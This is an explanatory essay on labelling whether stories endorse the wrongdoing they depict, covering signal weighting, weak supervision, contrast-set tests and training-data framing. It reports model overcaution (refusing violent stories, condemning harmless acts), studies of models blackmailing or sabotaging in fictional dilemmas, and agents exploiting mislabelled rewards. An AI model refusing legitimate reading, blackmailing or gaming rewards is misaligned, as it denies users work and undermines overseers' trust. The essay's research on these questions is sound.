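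Wu and Piper's data suggest that the uniformity of GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals across languages reflects a broader problem than cultural bias. Most of the variety in the morals people wrote was between individuals rather than between languages, and the models lacked that variety as well. On a scale where identical morals score 1, morals written by two people who spoke different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. For two people who spoke the same language, the average was only 0.011 higher, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

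Readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own region, even when all the morals were about the right story, which is some evidence that culture matters to them. But telling a model where its reader comes from does not reliably reproduce such differences. The main prompts already asked the models to answer as a native speaker from a given country. When the researchers also wrote the prompts in that country's language, Gemini's morals became more varied and GPT-4o's became less varied.

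The study asked for morals, not verdicts on characters. To check a model's verdicts, a project can ask readers from two or three communities to label the same 50 acts, then see whether the model's labels are consistently closer to one group's. If they are, the project should record that group as the endorser instead of "readers".

### When depicting harm counts as approving of it

Companies train models to avoid producing harmful text, and many also use models to *moderate* text, or decide what a site should remove. A model trained this way might treat a story about cruelty as if it recommended cruelty.

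The difference between endorsing behavior and depicting it is related to the one philosophers draw between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. A man who shouts a slur at his neighbour uses it, while a witness who tells a court what he shouted only mentions it. In fiction, a character can use a slur while the narrator mentions it to show what the character is like. A program that searches for the slur will treat all three cases the same way.

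This confusion can spoil endorsement labels in three ways:

- The model refuses to read the story, and the project has no label.
- It labels a cruel act "condemned" because cruelty is wrong, although the narrator enjoys it.
- It labels a cruel act "endorsed" because the story describes it at length, although the narrator is appalled.

A model's refusals to judge a character are likely to cluster in the most violent stories. If a project records each refusal as "condemned", the stories most likely to endorse cruelty will appear to reject it most firmly. Refusals should count as missing labels, and people should read those stories.

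The overcautious models in the study by Yu and colleagues condemned harmless acts after reading about harmful ones, but that result doesn't show whether they read the stories as approving of harm. A direct test would keep the act fixed and change only the narrator's stance. Researchers could write 100 short scenes of a beating, each in three versions, in which the narrator admires it, condemns it or only reports it. A system that flags 80 of the admiring scenes and 20 of the condemning ones is responding to the approval, while one that flags 80 and 75 is responding to the beating.

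A moderator can still have good reasons to flag a text that approves of nothing. A working recipe for poison is just as dangerous when the villain recites it and the narrator disapproves. People can also present a harmful request as fiction. In doubtful cases, the sensible choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a text promotes harm, *M* the cost of missing it if it does, and *F* the cost of flagging it if it doesn't. Flagging is the better choice when

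*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If missing a harmful text is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the moderator should flag anything with more than a 10 percent chance of promoting harm. This policy can be right even though up to nine in ten texts near that threshold will be harmless.

A moderation flag means that a story is too risky to leave up without review, not that the story endorses what it depicts. A project that reuses these flags as endorsement labels would therefore mislabel many war novels, crime stories and survivors' memoirs, even if the moderator applied its own standard correctly.

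## Combining the signals and testing the result

Signals read separately often conflict about whether a story endorses an act. In the Ana story, the happy outcome and the warm portrayal suggest that the story endorses the forgery, while the closing reproach suggests that it doesn't. A simple vote would favor endorsement two to one, but it would give a lucky promotion as much weight as an explicit comment, and it would count the same evidence twice when two signals respond to the same feature.

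### Weighing the evidence with odds

Multiplying odds lets some signals count for more than others. Odds of 3 to 1 mean an act is three times as likely to be endorsed as not, which is a probability of 75 percent. Each signal has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how often it appears with endorsed acts divided by how often it appears with other acts. A ratio above 1 favors endorsement, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

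final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Here is the calculation for Ana's forgery, with the implied author as the endorser. All the ratios are invented.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability of endorsement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| Happy outcome | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75 |
| Warm portrayal | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90 |
| Disapproving comment | 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82 |

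Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether the act is endorsed. Outcome and warmth probably aren't, because writers tend to give likeable characters happy endings whatever those characters have done. If the two are one cue, we should count it once. The odds are then 1 × 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 to 1, and the probability falls from 82 to 60 percent.

### Estimating the ratios and the overlap

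Real ratios have to come from stories that people have labeled. Suppose readers label 100 acts as endorsed and 100 as not endorsed. A happy outcome follows 60 of the endorsed acts and 20 of the others, so its ratio is 0.60 / 0.20, or 3. With this many acts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.6. With only 10 acts in each group and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.8 to 11, which is too wide to tell whether a happy outcome favors endorsement at all.

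The starting odds must come from a random sample of acts. If the implied author endorses only one act in four, the starting odds are 1 to 3, and Ana's odds fall from 1.5 to 1 to 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33 percent.

We can measure the overlap between outcome and warmth by checking whether warmth still separates endorsed acts from the rest among acts with happy outcomes. In the example, 60 endorsed acts and 20 others have happy outcomes.

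| Warm portrayals among the 60 endorsed acts | Warm portrayals among the 20 other acts | Ratio for warmth, given a happy outcome | Ana's final probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 18 | 1 | 60 |
| 54 | 12 | 1.5 | 69 |
| 54 | 6 | 3 | 82 |

Warmth adds no information beyond the outcome in the first row, but as much as an independent signal would in the last. With more than three or four signals, the groups become too small for this method, so a regression model that estimates all the weights together is more practical.

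Signals can also correct one another. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Weakly Supervised Learning (WeaSuL)* (2021) used true labels to measure how word cues in film reviews depend on each other. "Best" and "great" strongly reinforced each other, while "not worth" corrected the mistakes that a search for "worth" would make. Similarly, in the last sentence of the Ana story, the few words after "She sleeps well" turn an apparently happy outcome into a reproach, so a program shouldn't count her sleep as a reward.

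The signals overlap most when one of them is a language model's judgment of the whole story. That judgment already reflects the ending, the adjectives and the reproach, so multiplying it by the other ratios counts them all twice. Reader reviews have the same problem.

Asking more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

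effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine model judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. If each judge's "endorsed" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 2, nine independent votes would give odds of 512 to 1, while two would give 4 to 1.

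Those models weren't judging stories, so the figure for endorsement may differ. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with another panel, where ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Judges from different model families or with different prompt styles still shared many errors. A human reader, or a program that looks at only one kind of evidence, will probably add more than a tenth model.

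### Combining signals when labels are scarce

*Weak supervision* combines noisy sources of labels so that people don't have to label every item by hand. In *Snorkel* (2017), Ratner, Bach and colleagues describe a system in which users write simple rules that each vote on an item or abstain. The software estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, weights the votes accordingly, and uses them to train a final model.

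It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without correct answers, but a simplified case shows how it can work. Suppose three signals always vote "endorsed" or "not endorsed", and their errors are unrelated. Let *a* be a signal's accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, so that 90 percent accuracy is 0.8. For any two signals, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their *a* values. Three signals form three pairs, which is enough to work out all three accuracies:

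*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃), where *c*₁₂ is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate for signals 1 and 2

The calculation fails when the signals share errors. In this invented example, outcome and warmth share many of their errors, so they agree on 80 percent of acts. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 62 percent.

| Signal | True accuracy (%) | Estimate if errors are unrelated (%) | Estimate if outcome and warmth share errors (%) |
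|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 70 | 70 | 82 |
| Warmth | 80 | 80 | 97 |
| Narrator's comment | 90 | 90 | 75 |

The two overlapping signals appear to confirm each other, so the method overrates both and ranks the best signal last. Snorkel therefore estimates correlations between rules as well as their accuracies. Estimating both improved the final model's performance by 5.81 percent compared with counting each rule's vote equally. On average, the system came within 3.60 percent of models trained on large hand-labeled collections. The tasks included medical text and images but no fiction.

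Other work by members of the same group suggests that the correlations can matter a lot. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) reports gains of up to 4.64 F-score points over methods that assume independence. In a test described in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017), researchers added copies of a rule that voted at random, and a method that learned the correlations stopped the copies from outvoting the real rules.

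In stories, outcome, warmth and reviews may agree because all three measure how much people like a character. Software that uses only their votes would then learn to predict liking and report high accuracy at that. A few hundred acts with human labels are still needed to check that the shared pattern is endorsement.

### When a comment should outweigh the rest

The narrator's comment determines the narrator's label, regardless of outcome or warmth. A comment should also outweigh the other signals for the implied author's label if it is about this particular act, the voice is clearly the narrator's, and nothing else in the story undermines the narrator.

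The reproach in the Ana story is mainly about her sleep, so a ratio of 0.5 is reasonable. If the narrator had said "It was wrong of her to sign, and no rescue could change that", the ratio might be 0.05. The odds of endorsement, with outcome and warmth counted once, would then be 0.15 to 1, a probability of 13 percent.

Doubt about whose voice a comment is in should reduce its weight as evidence. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the reproach is the narrator's, with a ratio of 0.5, and a one in four chance that it is Ana's own thought, which is no evidence about the implied author and so has a ratio of 1. The average ratio is about 0.63, which puts Ana's probability at 65 percent instead of 60. When a narrator like Humbert defends his own conduct, the ratio should be close to 1, because he would defend it whatever the book's values were.

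Comments are also rare, and a program that finds none should abstain instead of voting against endorsement. Ratner and colleagues use a similar case to explain why votes need weights. In their example, one source seldom votes but is usually right, and another always votes but is often wrong. When the two disagree, an unweighted vote is a tie.

### When to answer "left open"

When the odds start at 1 to 1, a story can end up with a probability near 50 percent either because it contains no relevant signals or because its signals cancel out, as ratios of 9 and 1/9 do. The right label is probably "not addressed" in the first case and "left open" in the second, so a project should store the separate ratios as well as the final probability.

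Even strong signals in both directions don't prove that the story leaves the question open, because one of them may be a mistake. A person should check that both are about the act. If the signals are few and weak, the program should report that it is unsure and pass the story to a reader.

Suppose a project answers "endorsed" only above 80 percent. Ana's forgery would pass at 82 percent if the project ignored the overlap between outcome and warmth. Accounting for the overlap lowers the figure to 60 percent, so the forgery doesn't pass. "Left open" is the better answer because the story has real evidence on both sides.

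### Testing the combined labels

The test stories must be different from those that supplied the ratios. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort to run, since a program that fails them doesn't need the others.

The program should beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common label, and its MCC should be clearly above 0. It should also beat its own best signal. Kohli's panel did not do this on another set of sentence pairs, where the best single model scored 84.2 percent and all nine together scored 77.7 percent. A project with this result should use only its best signal.

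This is also the time to check the probabilities. Of the acts that the program rates as about 80 percent likely to be endorsed, people should have labeled about 80 percent as endorsed. If they labeled closer to 60 percent that way, the program is probably counting some evidence twice.

**Disputed and agreed items.** Suppose a test has 80 acts on which readers agreed and 20 on which they split. A program that is right on 95 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second has an overall accuracy of 86 percent, which hides that it is guessing on the disputed acts. Language models are weakest on such cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited forum dilemmas, 54.0 percent of the verdicts that had blamed nobody changed, compared with 8.9 percent of those that had blamed the other person. For disputed acts, a project should compare the program's probabilities with the spread of readers'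 answers. If the program is as confident about the disputed acts as about the agreed ones, that is also a sign of failure.

A project that trained on folktales might test on a new genre and period, such as crime novels of the 1930s. If the score drops to the new collection's baseline, the method has failed to transfer, and the ratios can help explain why. In tragedies, for example, admirable people come to bad ends, so a happy outcome may have a ratio near 1 instead of 3. The remedy is to label some stories from the new genre and estimate its ratios separately.

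With 100 acts in each collection and an accuracy of around 80 percent, a drop of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

**Edits that change one signal.** A program can pass the earlier tests by using a shortcut that happens to work in every collection. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed editing test items slightly so that the correct answer changes. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a program is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every version right.

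One of their ten datasets contained film reviews. Editors turned 488 reviews from positive to negative or the reverse while keeping most of the wording. A version of BERT scored 93.8 percent on the original test and 84.2 percent on the edited reviews. People scored 94.3 and 93.9 percent, so the edited reviews weren't much harder to understand. BERT got both versions right in 77.8 percent of pairs. If its 93.8 percent also held for the reviews that the editors chose, it almost never got both versions wrong, so it gave both versions the same label in about 22 percent of pairs.

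For stories rather than reviews, *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) provides a useful model. It replaces the second sentence of a five-sentence story with one that contradicts it, and the task is to rewrite the ending with as few changes as possible. Ana's story needs the same care. If she asks her employer to sign instead of forging the signature, "never found out" no longer makes sense and has to be removed too. For moral dilemmas, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes adding only a consequence, an emotional detail or a relationship. One of the consequences it adds is preventing a miscarriage of justice, which is close to Ana's motive.

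The table shows edits to the Ana story and the effect each should have on the narrator's label for the forgery, which was "condemned, mildly".

| What changes | Edit | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Ana loses her job when the firm closes | Same label | The label becomes harsher |
| Tone of narration | "Better than she has a right to" becomes "as anyone would who had done right" | "Endorsed" | The label stays the same |
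| Charm | "Kind and hard-working" becomes "sour and idle" | Same label | The label becomes harsher |
| Name | Ana becomes Ingrid | Same label | The label changes more often than it does when the program simply runs again |

Only the tone edit should change the answer. A program that changes its answer after any edit would pass the tone test, so the other edits are needed to detect it. The tone edit detects programs that always give the same answer.

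Gardner and colleagues recommend that the dataset's designers write the edits that change the answer, without looking at a model's responses. Most of their edits took one to three minutes each. A language model can write the simpler ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this and left it out of the models they tested. Two people checked 100 of its edits, and 94 percent passed every check. Failing a contrast set shows that a program relies on the wrong cues, but passing doesn't prove that it can recognize endorsement, since nobody can write every possible edit.

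A model may know what critics say about a famous novel and repeat it without working anything out from the text, so the surest test uses stories written for the project and never published. Recent texts are easier to find, but they go out of date. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 because their models were unlikely to have seen them, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them.

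The program fails this test if its accuracy is much lower on new stories than on famous ones of the same type. The new stories might be harder, so readers should label both sets. If readers agree with each other equally often on both sets but the program's accuracy falls by 20 points on the new one, memorization of the famous stories is a likely explanation.

### What mistakes cost in training

Projects use endorsement labels to filter training text, to annotate it, or to reward an agent. The same labeling mistake has different consequences in each case.

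| Use | Calling condemned wrongdoing "endorsed" | Calling approved wrongdoing "condemned" |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The filter drops a story that explains why something is wrong | A story that recommends the act stays in |
| Annotating | The story stays in with a label that contradicts its lesson | The model learns that admiring narration is a form of criticism |
| Rewarding an agent | The agent earns points for doing wrong | The agent avoids the act, but for a reason the story doesn't support |

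Filters often remove stories that show wrongdoing without endorsing it, partly because most stories that show wrongdoing don't endorse it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 stories that show wrongdoing also endorse it. A filter that catches 80 percent of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest will remove 3,200 stories, half of which don't endorse wrongdoing, and miss 400 that do.

Web filters have the same trouble. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trained a classifier to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, and most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reports of harm.

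Some designers deliberately filter out depictions of wrongdoing, even when the text condemns it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) filters documents written to teach a model how ChatGPT behaves. It rejects any document in which ChatGPT breaks its rules, even if the writer calls this a failure, but may keep one in which the violation is only hypothetical. This can be sensible when the character is the model being trained, because a report of misconduct suggests that the model typically behaves that way, whether or not anyone approves. The argument is much weaker for stories about people like Ana.

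Labeling mistakes are most dangerous when the labels are used as rewards. An agent tries many actions and repeats those that score best, so it can find the few that the program has mislabeled and keep choosing them. Actions labeled "left open" or "not addressed" should get no reward, because even a half-reward would reinforce acts that no one has approved.

### Does framing in training text affect conduct?

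These downsides depend on whether a model learns anything from how a text frames the conduct it shows. The evidence suggests that it does, although no experiment has directly tested the effect of a narrator's disapproval in fiction.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on different versions of the same web data. They then trained each model to follow instructions safely, trained it further on school mathematics, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

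| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6 |
| The same, plus examples of refusing | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |

Removing everything unsafe made the model slightly worse, while adding explanations and refusals made it better. One original page listed a postcard of a lynching without comment. In the rewrite, a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong, which is the kind of judgment a disapproving narrator would supply. But each step also added new text, so we can't credit the gains to disapproval alone.

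Maini and colleagues also marked harmful passages with a special tag during the original training, which let the system steer its output away from text likely to carry the tag. The success rate fell to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they introduced the tag only during later training. This favors annotating text early over correcting a finished model. But the tag recorded whether a passage was harmful, not whether it approved of the harm.

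Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) got a different result from filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI. The models trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from that text lowered this to 31 percent, adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9 percent.

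Filtering helped in this study and hurt in the other. The two filters removed different material, and one study measured choices while the other measured resistance to harmful requests. In both studies, adding good examples worked better than filtering alone. Many of the documents about well-behaved AIs show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, so a filter that dropped every mention of wrongdoing would have removed them.

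The harm from the bad examples was less consistent. On questions with no matching training documents, the bad examples made no difference, and after further safety training, the model that had seen them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Keeping some approved wrongdoing in the training data may therefore do less lasting damage than one would expect from the 51 percent figure.

The clearest sign that stated reasons matter comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Claude would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Training on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also gave ethical reasons for resisting lowered the rate to about 3 percent. The AI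 did the right thing in both sets of examples, which differed mainly in the explanation.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) together with fiction about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories narrated the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which part of the fiction mattered, and any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

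Disapproving of a behavior in a text may not keep a model from learning it if the text also shows exactly how to do it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained a small model on examples of insecure computer code. The model wrote insecure code 16.7 percent of the time before training, 83.3 percent after training on examples without warnings, and 76.7 percent after training on examples that said "DO NOT USE". The published rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With so few outputs, the results are still compatible with the warnings having a true benefit of 20 percentage points.

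The warning-trained model also included the warning in every output. A model that writes a theft along with the narrator's disapproval has correctly learned to imitate a moral story, but an agent that commits a theft is still misbehaving even if it adds a disapproving remark.

For a direct test with fiction, researchers could take stories that condemn wrongdoing and train one model on the originals, a second on copies without the condemnation, and a third on copies that praise the wrongdoing. They should then test how the models behave in situations unlike those in the stories. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas resembling their test, its score on that test improved, but separate audits found no matching improvement in its behavior elsewhere.
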